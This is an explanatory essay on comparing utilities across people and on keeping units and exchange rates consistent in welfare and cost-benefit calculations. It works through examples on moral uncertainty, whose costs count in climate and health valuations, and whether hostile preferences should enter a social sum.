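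Their own example shows what is wrong with that judgement. A connoisseur and a beginner are sharing two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur can detect many more differences between the wines, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the beginner could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking some, so a planner who thinks ahead may want to share it. But that doesn't help a beginner whose palate will never improve. More generally, noticing small differences is not the same as caring about them. Someone who can distinguish twenty shades of contentment doesn't obviously gain more from becoming content than someone who can distinguish five.

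### When do utilities share a unit?

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside the people they are comparing. In their theory, utilities are comparable if some common change raises everyone's number by the same amount, whatever the starting point. If t measures the size of the change, then for every person i,

uᵢ(outcome after a change of size t) = uᵢ(outcome) + t.

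Money would provide a common unit for people's utilities if an extra pound always added 1 to the utility of whoever received it. A percentage change in consumption could also provide one. If everyone's utility rises with the logarithm of the quantities they consume, increasing all those quantities by 1% raises everyone's utility by about 0.01.

Caradonna and Raines also give a test for whether a common unit exists. A common unit requires that, from each outcome, some small change raises everyone's utility at a rate of 1. That change would also raise any weighted sum of their utilities at a rate of 1, as long as the weights add up to 1. So utilities fail the test at an outcome if there are such weights, some possibly negative, for which no small change affects the weighted sum. Under a mild technical condition, utilities that pass the test at every outcome share a unit.

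They then show that a planner should add comparable utilities. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule can turn people's rankings into a social ranking without comparing their utilities. He once said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." If a planner compares utilities in a common unit, and otherwise satisfies conditions like Arrow's, the only possible rule is to maximise their sum.

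The theory is also relevant to Weymark's complaint that the VNM scale is arbitrary. Caradonna and Raines find that in a group with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, the only comparable utilities are suitably scaled VNM utilities, their logarithms and combinations of the two. Cubing everyone's expected utility, for example, would generally destroy the common unit. When everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, relative utilitarianism corresponds to one particular unit, which is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best.

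A tax example shows the difference a common unit can make. Three households buy two goods, each priced at 1. The first two households each have an income of 1, and the third has an income of 2. They spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on the first good. Reform A raises the price of the first good and reform B raises the price of the second, each by enough to bring in one unit of revenue.

Caradonna and Raines use an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes as the common unit. To a first approximation, a household's loss is the share of its income that it spends on the taxed good, multiplied by the price rise. The price rise is 10/23 under A and 10/17 under B, so the total losses are

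A: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) × 10/23 ≈ 0.65

B: (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) × 10/17 ≈ 0.88.

Reform A is therefore better.

Economists often use a money measure instead, calculating how much each household would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is now. With reference prices of 2 and 1, the losses add up to 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B. B ranks higher because the same percentage loss counts three times as much for the third household as for the first, and the third household spends most of its income on the good that A taxes. Although all three money measures use the same reference prices, they fail the test, so no common unit could justify adding them.

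This doesn't prove that A is better for people. At current prices, the two reforms cost the households the same amount of money in total. Counting percentage losses equally gives a pound twice as much weight in the first household as in the third, as a distributional weight with an elasticity of 1 would. Someone who thinks the value of an extra pound falls more slowly as income rises has a reason to reject percentage loss as the unit.

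The theory also doesn't always provide a single unit. Suppose Ada and Ben choose between gambles over their four options, and we shift probability from staying at home to a mixture of the sea and the hills. If the mixture is 75% sea and 25% hills, a complete shift raises Ada's expected utility by 2.5 and Ben's by 25. If we treat these gains as equal, the city has the highest total. With 70% sea and 30% hills, the gains are 2 and 30, and treating them as equal gives the sea the highest total. With 80% sea and 20% hills, the gains are 3 and 20, and the hills have the highest total. All three shifts meet the definition of a common unit, so the planner needs some other reason to choose between them.

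Sometimes no common unit exists. If the sea and the hills are the only options, any shift in probability that helps Ada hurts Ben, so no change can raise both their utilities.

Caradonna and Raines do not claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel. Suppose Ada has a sister with exactly the same preferences. Any common unit gives them the same utilities, apart from a constant. This would be true even if the sister were the person Jevons imagined, who feels everything a thousand times as strongly. A planner who counts the sisters equally still makes the assumption that Robbins was willing to accept on grounds of convenience or ethics.

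## What goes wrong when utilons, dollars and welfare units are mixed?

A planner who counts Ada and her sister equally has at least chosen an exchange rate between them. Many calculations contain exchange rates that nobody chose, because someone added or averaged numbers without checking their units. We can usually detect the mistake by changing a unit or zero point that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

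### Subtracting dollars from utilons

Suppose option A gives 10 utilons and costs $5, while option B gives 4 utilons and costs nothing. If we subtract dollars from utilons, A scores 5 and B scores 4, so A ranks higher. If we double the size of the utilon, the number of utilons each option gives is halved. A then scores 5 − 5 = 0 and B scores 2, so B ranks higher even though the options haven't changed. B also ranks higher if we keep the original utilon but count the cost in cents, because A then scores 10 − 500 = −490 and B still scores 4.

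Subtracting dollars from utilons implicitly values each utilon at $1, whatever its size. A gives 6 more utilons than B and costs $5 more, so A is better only if a utilon is worth more than about $0.83. With a utilon twice as large, A gives 3 more and the threshold is about $1.67, which is the same price for the same benefit. To fix the calculation, we choose a price r in dollars per utilon and compare r × utilons − dollars for each option. If we change the size of the utilon, we then have to change r to match.

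Other uses of the money can determine how many dollars a utilon is worth. If a charity produces 2 utilons for each dollar, choosing B and giving the $5 to the charity yields 14 utilons, compared with 10 from A. A utilon costs only $0.50 at the charity, so there is no reason to pay $0.83 for each extra utilon from A. Dividing utilons by dollars is legitimate here because rescaling the utilon changes every ratio by the same factor.

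Exchange rates that nobody chose also caused the problems with the job weights that ignored ranges and the money measure that reversed the ranking of two tax reforms.

### What would it mean to double your utility?

Puzzles about risk often include an offer to double someone's utility. In one such puzzle, a player draws cards, each with a 90% chance of doubling the player's utility and a 10% chance of killing the player. If the player's life scores 10 and death scores 0, drawing a card has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the player should draw. But we may subtract 9 from every score, so that the same life scores 1 and death scores −9. Doubling then takes the player to 2, and drawing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0.9, which is less than 1, so the player should refuse. If the player's life scores −5, doubling lowers the score to −10.

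"Double" means a prize 10 units above the player's present life in the first case and 1 unit above it in the second. *Pinpointing Utility* recommends stating a starting point and a unit, which removes the ambiguity. If we measure from death, doubling puts the prize as far above the player's present life as that life is above death. By the definition of VNM utility, the player is then indifferent between carrying on as before and an even chance of the prize or death, and would accept the gamble if the chance of the prize were 90%.

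Someone who would refuse every gamble of this kind isn't necessarily irrational. Perhaps no possible life is that good for them, in which case nobody can make them the offer. This possibility matters more as the game goes on. After 60 draws, the player has less than a 0.2% chance of being alive, but the expected utility is enormous because a survivor would score 10 × 2⁶⁰, or more than ten billion billion. If a player's utility has an upper limit, eventually no prize could double it.

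Doubling a physical amount is clearer. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing this one. *Flipping Out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a similar bet, in which the prize is "slightly more than double everything I value", and asks what that would mean. Two Earths contain twice as many people as one. To conclude that they contain twice as much value, we also have to assume that an empty universe has a value of zero and that the second Earth adds as much as the first. Those are moral claims, and someone could reject either without making a mistake about probability.

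### A useless option that reverses a choice

An arbitrary zero also causes problems in rules that favour people who are worse off. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, imagines Ann and Bob, whose lives are equally miserable. A planner can raise both people's welfare by 1 unit or only Bob's by 3. The planner ranks options by adding the square roots of people's welfare, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less.

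This rule breaks down if anyone's welfare is negative, because negative numbers have no real square roots. The planner might try to avoid the problem by setting the zero at the worst level anyone could end up with. Ann and Bob then both start at 0, and the totals are

help both: √1 + √1 = 2

help Bob: √0 + √3 ≈ 1.73.

The planner helps both. Now suppose a third option becomes available, which would make both lives 100 units worse. Nobody wants it, but it moves the zero down by 100, and the totals become

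help both: √101 + √101 ≈ 20.10

help Bob: √100 + √103 ≈ 20.15.

The planner now helps only Bob. The square root graph is steep near zero and almost straight further up. When the zero is 100 units lower, Ann and Bob both appear well off, so the rule hardly favours whoever has less, and the planner chooses 3 units for Bob over 2 units shared between him and Ann. An official who wanted a particular result could get it by adding a terrible option to the list or removing one.

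A simple sum would favour Bob in both cases, by 3 to 2 and then by 203 to 202. But the square root rule needs a fixed zero. If that zero is the neutral point, it can't be moved, so a planner who may face lives below it needs a different rule.

One candidate is the Kolm-Pollak rule, which gives each person the score −e^(−λw), where w is the person's welfare, and adds the scores. A larger λ gives more priority to the worse off. The rule works for negative welfare, and moving the zero of the welfare scale multiplies every option's total by the same positive number, so it never changes the ranking.

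### Counting one benefit twice

Suppose Ruth would pay £4,000 a year to be free of her back pain. A treatment that would end the pain costs £5,000 a year and would raise her life satisfaction by 0.3 points. At the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, that gain is worth £3,900 a year. An analyst who adds these two valuations of the same benefit gets £7,900 and approves the treatment, although it costs more than either valuation.

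The £4,000 should already cover everything Ruth expects the treatment to do for her, including making her life more satisfying. The two figures are alternative estimates of the same benefit, so the analyst should choose one or report both as a range. A typical sign of double counting is that the total benefit grows whenever someone thinks of another way to measure it. House prices are a common source of this error. If people pay more to live near a new park because they enjoy it, adding the rise in prices to the value of their enjoyment counts the same benefit twice.

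Sometimes the overlap is only partial. The treatment might also free Ruth's husband from looking after her. His gain should be added to the total if she thought only of herself when she named £4,000. But if she was also thinking of him, her figure already includes some or all of his gain, and the analyst has to find out how much.

Costs and distributional weights can also be counted twice. If the 10 utilons from option A are a VNM utility for the whole outcome, they already reflect the loss of $5, and we should simply compare 10 with 4. GiveWell's unit, a doubling of consumption, already includes a distributional weight, so applying another would correct for poverty twice.

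### Averaging uncertain exchange rates

Stating an exchange rate is not always enough, because we may be unsure what it is. Suppose a donor thinks that a chicken's welfare counts either for as much as a human's or for one hundredth as much, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. In human units, the average value of a chicken is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505 humans.

In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or 1, so the average value of a human is

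0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5 chickens.

That makes a chicken worth 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a human. If the same money could help either one human or ten chickens, the donor should help the chickens according to the first calculation (5.05 to 1) and the human according to the second (50.5 to 10).

The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the choice of unit determines which possibility dominates the average. The 0.505 comes almost entirely from the possibility that chickens count equally, and the 50.5 from the possibility that humans count a hundred times as much. The choice of unit matters much less when the range is narrow. If a WELLBY is equally likely to be worth £10,000 or £16,000, the average is £13,000, while averaging WELLBYs per pound and converting back gives about £12,300.

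The donor's difficulty resembles an old puzzle in which you pick at random between two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should swap. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. The argument fails because "the amount in my envelope" stands for a different sum in each case. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping is equally likely to gain or lose you $10, depending on whether you hold the smaller or the larger sum.

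*Variations on the Two Envelopes Problem* (2014) describes a variant in which the amount in player A's envelope is set first, and a coin toss then determines whether player B's envelope contains twice or half as much. If A has €100, B has €200 or €50, which averages €125. Swapping does give A an expected gain of €25, or 25%, and B an expected loss of €25. Averaging the ratios works here because A's amount is the same however the coin lands. So the donor needs to know whether the welfare of a human, or of a chicken, has the same value in both possibilities.

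### Does anything keep the same value?

Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* argues that this depends on whether the uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose we value pleasure and measure it by the activity of certain neurons. We know that a human scores 1, but two elephants together are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. The human's score is the same either way, so we can compare it with the elephants' expected score of 1.25, and we should favour the elephants.

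Now suppose we know all the facts but can't decide between two moral views. One counts every animal equally, so two elephants count twice as much as a human. The other weights animals by their number of neurons, so two elephants count half as much as a human on the essay's simplified figures. If each view gives the human a value of 1, the average again favours the elephants. Multiplying every number in the second view by 1,000 doesn't change what that view recommends, but it makes the average favour the human by 500.5 to 251. We had the same problem when we tried to add Ada's and Ben's utilities.

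Uncertainty about one's own preferences can have this effect too, as the essay shows with an example from a 2013 post. In a version adapted to the three holidays, someone prefers the city to staying at home and the sea to both. They think the sea is equally likely to be twice as far above home as the city is, or ten times as far. They must choose between the city and a gamble that gives them a 20% chance of the sea and otherwise leaves them at home. On average, the gamble is worth 1.2 and the city 1 if the unit is the step from home to the city, but the gamble is worth 0.2 and the city 0.3 if the unit is the step from home to the sea.

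Some researchers who estimate animals' capacity for welfare respond by holding the value of human welfare fixed. They argue that we know from experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and that learning more about neurons wouldn't make it feel better or worse. In their view, we are uncertain only about how much of that a chicken can feel, so 0.505 is the right average. Critics imagine a human and an alien who are equally unsure about each other's welfare. By this reasoning, each should think the other's welfare matters more, which is odd if their situations are the same. Defenders reply that the situations differ, because each has direct evidence about only one kind of experience.

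That reply is reasonable for a single kind of feeling. But someone unsure how much human pleasure matters compared with satisfied human preferences could use either one as the human unit, and the two choices may give different averages.

Another approach gives every moral view's scores the same range, as relative utilitarianism does with people's utilities. In the donor's case, one human then ties with exactly ten chickens, compared with about two if we average in human units and about fifty if we average in chicken units. The Reducing Suffering essay objects that the rule tends to favour selfishness. Someone who is unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals can move their own welfare much further towards its maximum than they can move everyone's.

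The essay's author prefers to replace a common unit with a "moral parliament", in which each view controls a share of the resources and can bargain with the others. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, planned something similar in 2018, with separate budgets that each had their own measure of success. It proposed this because measuring value in human units would probably lead it to concentrate on animals, while measuring it in chicken units would favour humans even if the human-centred view had only a 10% chance of being right.

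Separate budgets also let funders take unusually good opportunities that they would miss under a single budget. In Open Philanthropy's illustration, a chicken's year of life counts for 0.5% of a human's, which makes campaigns for cage-free hens 2,500 times as cost-effective as the best ordinary health charities. A new medical treatment 1,000 times as cost-effective as those charities would still lose to the campaigns under a single budget, but a budget for human welfare would pay for it. Somebody still has to decide how large each budget should be, though, and separate budgets don't help with a single choice that can't be divided, such as whether to spare one human or two elephants from pain.

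The donor is probably uncertain about both a factual question, how intensely chickens suffer, and a moral one, whether equally intense suffering matters equally in chickens and humans. If human suffering is the fixed point, it is sensible to average over the answers to the factual question in human units. A single average over the moral views would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, so it is better to show the result under each view.

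### Keeping the units attached

Nebel proposes treating welfare as a quantity with a dimension, so Ann's welfare might be 1 util but never just the number 1. A util here is the value of an arbitrarily chosen life, or the difference in value between two lives. A shmutil is a unit of a different size.

Everyone agrees that the choice of unit for measuring welfare shouldn't matter. Matthew Adler, whose book Nebel is reviewing, and other theorists infer that multiplying everyone's welfare number by the same positive amount must never change the ranking of options. Nebel shows that this requirement excludes many reasonable views. Suppose a planner gives priority to anyone whose welfare is below 50. This planner prefers two people at 45 to one at 60 and one at 30. If we double all the numbers, everyone is above 50, and the planner regards 90 and 90 as no better than 120 and 60, which is a change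 in ranking that the requirement forbids.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave a similar example about pay. The French strikes of May 1968 ended with an equal percentage rise for everyone. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more and executives on 800 got 100 more, and the radicals felt cheated because the gap in pounds had grown. They understood the units, even if we may disagree with them about fairness.

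If we keep the units, we can tell a real doubling of welfare from a switch to a unit half the size, just as we can tell a pay rise from a switch to half-dollars. The planner's threshold of 50 utils is the same amount of welfare as 100 half-utils, so the planner can use it without believing that the util is the one correct unit. Similarly, someone who wants water to reach 100 degrees Celsius so that it boils doesn't have to believe that Celsius is the one correct scale.

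Under the Kolm-Pollak rule, changing the unit of welfare while keeping λ the same can reverse a planner's choice. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 0, λ is 1, and the planner can give them 1 util each or give Bob 3. Helping both scores −2e^(−1) ≈ −0.74 and helping only Bob scores −1 − e^(−3) ≈ −1.05, so the planner helps both. If we instead measure welfare in shmutils, each equal to 10 utils, the possible gains are 0.1 each or 0.3 for Bob. With λ still at 1, the scores are about −1.81 and −1.74, so the planner helps only Bob. Adler rejects the rule because of this kind of reversal. Nebel replies that λ has a unit. An exponent can't have one, so λ must be 1 per util, which is 10 per shmutil. If we convert λ along with the gains, the scores don't change and the planner still helps both.

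Nebel's method lets a planner use thresholds and constants without claiming that welfare has a naturally correct unit, but it doesn't supply their values. Nebel compares λ with the gravitational constant, which physicists accept because their best theory needs it. Physicists can measure that constant, but the size of λ depends on a moral judgement about how much priority the worse off should have. Attaching units also doesn't show that Ann's util is as large as Bob's, or how many dollars either is worth.

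A more basic gap is that the earlier proposal simply assumed that we can add, multiply and divide amounts of welfare, as Nebel (2023) acknowledges in *Ethics without numbers*. That paper replaces the numbers with the degrees of goodness they are supposed to represent, and doesn't assume at the outset that these degrees have any numerical structure or that we can compare them between people.

Morreau and Weymark's *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (2016) had already addressed the same problem differently. Its main example is easiest to follow if the numbers are life expectancies. One policy gives two people 40 and 70 years, and another gives them 50 each. A planner adds up the years if everyone can expect at least 25, and otherwise favours whoever has the fewest. The first policy wins by 110 to 100. If all these lives become half as long, the first policy gives 20 and 35 years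 and the second gives 25 each, so the second wins. But if the planner records the shorter lives in half-years, the numbers are again 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. In the traditional theory, the same numbers must always give the same ranking, so the planner can't take account of everyone's life being half as long.

Morreau and Weymark therefore pair each set of numbers with a description of its scale. The planner has one ranking rule for years, with a threshold of 25, and another for half-years, with a threshold of 50. Converting years to half-years turns the first rule into the second. Nebel objects that this gives up on finding a single rule, and that it is unclear how welfare numbers would get their meaning. It is harder to describe the life that earns a 40 than it is for a teacher to describe the work that earns an A.

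Under either proposal, someone building a spreadsheet has to give every number a unit, including the thresholds. The proposals also have a similar drawback. Economists had used the old requirement to narrow down the acceptable ways of combining people's welfare, and without it they have to defend their choice of rule on ethical grounds.

### Checking a calculation

Suppose a council can afford either a pain clinic or a home insulation scheme. An analyst estimates that the clinic would produce 100 WELLBYs and cost £900,000. The insulation would produce 60 WELLBYs, save tenants £400,000 in heating bills and cost £700,000. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the clinic has a net benefit of £400,000 and the insulation £480,000.

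The analyst can first rescale one input together with its exchange rate. If people rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the gains become 1,000 and 600 points and the price becomes £1,300 per point. The net benefits should stay the same. If they don't, one of the formulas probably contains a number that nobody converted, such as a cut-off meant for the old scale.

Next, the analyst can shift the zero by adding 5 to everyone's satisfaction both before and after each programme. The gains stay the same, so the result should too. The result would change if the clinic also prevented deaths, because the value of a saved life depends on the neutral point. The analyst would then have to state and defend that point.

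It also helps to write down every exchange rate, including £13,000 per WELLBY and the more easily overlooked assumption that a pound saved by a tenant counts the same as a pound spent by the council. The analyst can then work out when the ranking would change. The clinic produces 40 more WELLBYs and the insulation is £600,000 better in money, so the clinic ranks first if a WELLBY is worth more than £15,000. The Treasury's range is £10,000 to £16,000, so the insulation ranks first at £13,000 but not at the top of the range.

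Finally, the analyst should trace each benefit to the people who receive it and count it once. Lower bills leave tenants with more money to spend, which makes them more satisfied. Suppose this accounts for 20 of the insulation's 60 WELLBYs. Those 20 are a second measure of the £400,000 in savings, so the analyst removes them. The insulation's net benefit falls to £220,000, which is less than the clinic's. The clinic now produces 60 more WELLBYs for an extra £600,000, so it is the better choice whenever a WELLBY is worth more than £10,000.

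## Whose preferences should the model represent?

The council's analyst compared the pain clinic with the insulation scheme by counting patients, tenants and the council's own budget, and valuing everyone's satisfaction at the Treasury's price. Someone had to decide who counts and whose judgement sets the values. The person who builds the model, the body that decides and the people affected can each answer those questions differently.

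The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of protecting schools from earthquakes. Suppose a town can strengthen a school of 500 pupils for $2 million. The work would last 50 years, during which 5,000 pupils would attend the school, and it would cut each pupil's risk of dying in a collapse by 1 in 20,000. The expected number of deaths prevented is therefore 0.25.

| Whose values | Value of the work | Advice |
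|---|---|---|
| The analyst, who thinks preventing a death is worth $10 million | $2.5 million | Build |
| The council, which has never paid more than $4 million to prevent a death | $1 million | Don't build |
| The 500 families with a child there now, who would each pay $600 | $0.3 million | Don't build |
| All 5,000 families over 50 years, at the same $600 each | $3 million | Build |

The analyst has no mandate to impose personal values on the town, but often decides whether the calculation covers five years or fifty. The council answers to voters, and most of the pupils who would benefit can't vote or haven't been born yet. Officials may prefer not to put any price on children's lives, but according to the textbook, they then tend to undervalue those lives.

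### Who has standing?

People have standing in an analysis if it counts their gains and losses. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) introduced the term from law, where it means the right to bring a case in court. The paper describes several ways to give someone standing. The person can take part in the decision, or the analyst can count their preferences. If they can't express preferences, the analyst can count their welfare instead, or somebody they did not choose can represent them.

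Economists disagree about how to decide whether to count the preferences of groups such as foreigners and criminals. Whittington and MacRae suggest that experts work this out together with the political community, while Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, looks for answers in the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, find that most government agencies offer only vague or permissive guidance on whose preferences to count.

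The choice of whether to count foreigners has reversed the result of an official calculation. In 2016 the US Bureau of Land Management required operators of oil and gas wells on federal land to waste less natural gas, which is mostly methane and warms the climate. The bureau estimated that over ten years the rule would cost $1.2 to $1.5 billion, save gas worth $603 to $764 million and prevent $1.6 to $1.9 billion of climate damage worldwide. That gave a net benefit of $740 million to $1 billion.

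In 2018, under a new president, the bureau repealed much of the rule. This time it counted only climate damage to the United States, which came to between $66 million and $259 million, and found that the repeal had a net benefit of $720 million to $1.083 billion. The bureau attributed the difference between the two analyses largely to the change from global to domestic damage. If we use the old methane figure in the new calculation and take the middle of each range, the repeal has a net cost of about $900 million.

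GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, isolates the effect of choosing whose damages to count. With the same models and 3% discount rate, the estimated damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 is $50 for the whole world and $7 for the United States alone.

Neither version of the methane rule survived in court. In July 2020 a federal judge in California threw out the repeal in *California v. Bernhardt* (2020). She found that the domestic estimate ignored 8 million Americans living abroad, American companies' foreign assets, and the effects of migration and disrupted trade. She also said economists had soundly rejected a purely domestic focus, but Resources' *The Trump Administration's Regulatory Repeal Agenda Faces Another Setback* replied that economists still legitimately debate it. In October a judge in Wyoming struck down most of the original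 rule, mainly because he thought the bureau was using its power over waste to regulate air pollution. He also faulted the bureau for not considering domestic costs and benefits separately, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Wyoming v. United States Department of Interior*. By then the bureau had stopped defending its own rule, and it conceded this point, according to the National Law Review's *Stay in your lane!* (2020).

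The case for counting only the preferences of a country's own citizens is that a government acts for them and they pay for its policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) sets out two common arguments for using global figures. Damage abroad can hurt Americans, and other countries may cut their emissions if the United States cuts its own. Both arguments appeal to what Americans gain, so neither gives foreigners standing. Suppose cutting a ton of emissions costs the United States $30, and each ton cut anywhere saves it $7. The country recovers its $30 only if its cut leads other countries to cut about 3.3 tons more, for a total of 4.3. Someone who thinks a country should count the harm it does to foreigners can support the cut even if no other country reduces its emissions in response.

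Domestic damage may also exceed the $7 figure. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) estimates from studies of temperature and national income that a ton emitted in 2030 will cost the United States $10 to $65. Adding deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99. The EPA's 2023 estimates of the global damage from a ton emitted in 2030 are $140 to $380, although the two sets of figures use different discount rates.

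US federal policy now mostly avoids the calculation. In a May 2025 White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law requires more, and to avoid putting a price even on those if they can. In *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, Chemnick (2025) reported the next month that the EPA had proposed to repeal limits on power plants' carbon emissions without pricing the climate damage, which leaves climate damage to Americans and foreigners alike out of the monetary analysis.

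### People who can't speak for themselves

Future people can't vote, answer surveys or pay for anything today. Under American guidance from 2003, today's society must give their interests some consideration, but the discount rate determines how much. $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $52,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $1,150 at 7%. Kysar objects in *Discounting . . . on Stilts* that this procedure settles what we owe to future generations before anyone has debated it. Part of the rate may be reasonable, since an extra dollar matters less to people who will be richer, but it is harder to defend discounting their welfare simply because they live later.

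Crespi (2011) argues in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that almost any policy slightly changes when people meet and have children, and therefore which children they have. Those children affect other people's lives, and eventually everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under a different policy. We can't ask how much these people would need as compensation for a warmer climate, because without the policy that warmed it they would never have been born. Crespi concludes that the recommendations of cost-benefit analysis are essentially irrelevant to the real choices.

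That conclusion is too strong if we measure welfare instead of compensation. We can prefer a future in which a billion people have good lives to one in which a different billion have worse lives, without claiming that anyone in the second has lost something. But then we have to give up the idea that a policy is bad only if it is worse for some particular person.

Children have preferences of their own but little money. If an analyst instead uses what parents would pay to reduce a risk to their child, reducing the same risk gets a lower value when the parents are poor. Using the same value for every death prevented avoids this, and it also covers orphans, whom a survey of parents would miss.

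Animals' welfare usually counts only as much as people value it. Leitzel and Shaikh, in *The economic standing of animals*, point out that analyses of farm policy leave out the animals' own preferences for better living conditions. Suppose a law giving more space to 5 million hens would cost shoppers $10 million, and people who care about hens would pay $6 million for it. The law fails because the benefit is less than the cost, and it would still fail if the hens suffered twice as much, unless people cared more as a result. If the hens' own preferences also count, and the extra space is worth $3 to each hen, the benefit rises by $15 million and the law passes. We have no market or survey that could supply the $3 figure, so counting animals' preferences means choosing one of the uncertain exchange rates that the donor faced with chickens.

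### Should patients or the public decide how bad an illness is?

People who agree that sick people count may still disagree about who should judge how bad an illness is. Ruth knows what it is like to live with back pain, but most of the people whose answers determine official QALY weights have to imagine it from a short description. Health agencies in Britain and the Netherlands use the public's values anyway, while Sweden's prefers patients' values, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of back pain.

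The main argument for using the public's preferences is that taxpayers fund the health service and may all need it one day. Those who favour using patients' preferences reply that the service exists to improve patients' lives, and that patients know more about their own lives. The debate continues, and *Whom should we ask?* systematically reviews the arguments.

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates two questions that this dispute often treats as one, namely who does the rating and whether they rate their own condition or an imagined one. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to imagined conditions, although patients gave lower values in time trade-offs. When patients rated their own condition and the public rated a description, the patients'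 values were higher. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from living with the condition rather than from other differences between patients and the public.

People can get used to a disability, but someone imagining one tends to think about the shock of losing an ability instead of the years that follow. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* warns that the public's ratings can misrepresent life with a disability for this reason. But patients may also rate themselves against lower expectations, like the labourer who stopped hoping for an education, and we can't always tell this apart from getting used to the disability.

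The gap between public and patient valuations varies in size and direction. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, the public gave lower values than survivors did. The same paper cites another study in which the public gave higher values than patients with breast or bowel cancer did.

A difference in method can look like a difference of opinion between patients and the public. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* compares a score of 0.56 from patients whose cancer was progressing with 0.30 from the British public. The public's score came from time trade-offs. The patients came from a trial that took only people who had responded well to chemotherapy, and their score came from the EQ-5D questionnaire. Patients tick boxes to describe their problems, and a formula, normally based on the public's values, turns their answers into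 a score. So 0.56 is probably not the patients' own valuation. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, also suspected that measurement methods explain most of the reported differences between patients and the public.

Using patients' higher values doesn't always help patients, because it raises the measured benefit of keeping them alive but lowers the measured benefit of curing them. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. Curing someone for ten years gains 4 QALYs at the public's weight and only 2 at the patients'. Saving the life of someone who will have the condition for ten years gains 6 QALYs at the public's weight and 8 at the patients'. This is why sighted people's low ratings of blindness trouble disability advocates, even though those ratings make treatments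 for blindness look better value.

Taxpayers have a good claim to decide how much to spend on health and which patients should have priority, but that doesn't make them experts on what deafness or back pain is like. An agency could give members of the public a detailed account of how patients live with a condition before asking them to value it. This would correct some of their mistakes about what the condition is like and keep the public's authority over the budget.

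### Which preferences about other people count?

People care about what happens to others as well as to themselves, and adding these concerns to a total can give odd results. Suppose a barrier on Ben's street would cost him £100 and he values it at £80. Ada, who is fond of him, would pay £30 to make him safer. Adding her £30 to his £80 gives £110, so the barrier seems worth building. But if Ada wants what Ben thinks is best for him, she should also mind that he would be £20 worse off, which makes her affection a reason not to build it. Her £30 belongs in the total only if she cares more about his safety than about his own view of what is best for him, or if she is willing to pay part of the cost.

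Posner and Sunstein (2020) argue that American agencies should count the losses people suffer when a policy goes against their moral concern for others, including foreigners, future generations and animals. They accept that preventing these losses is not the main reason to protect anyone. This would help hens that have no standing in the analysis, but their protection would depend on how many people feel sorry for them. If hens later gained standing, an analyst who still included what sympathisers would pay to protect them could count the same suffering twice.

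Hostile preferences are more troubling. Suppose 10,000 spectators would each gain one unit of utility from watching a man's humiliation, and he would lose 5,000. A simple sum of utilities is then 5,000 higher if he is humiliated. In 1977 Harsanyi proposed leaving preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice out of the sum. He thought utilitarians care about satisfying other people's wishes out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

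This argument gives a principled reason to ignore the spectators, however many there are. It is less clear what else the argument excludes. Wanting to see a murderer punished may come from malice or from a sense of justice. In *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, Zerbe (2018) asks the related question of whether an analysis should count the gains from crime. A burglar may enjoy a stolen television without wishing the owner any harm.

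Harsanyi's exclusion of envy can also conflict with people's unanimous preferences. Suppose Ada and Ben each buy an expensive car only because they envy the other's, and both would welcome a tax that led them to buy cheaper ones. If envy doesn't count, the model may reject a tax that everyone affected wants. Harsanyi's theorem can still apply, but only to the preferences that remain once envy is excluded.

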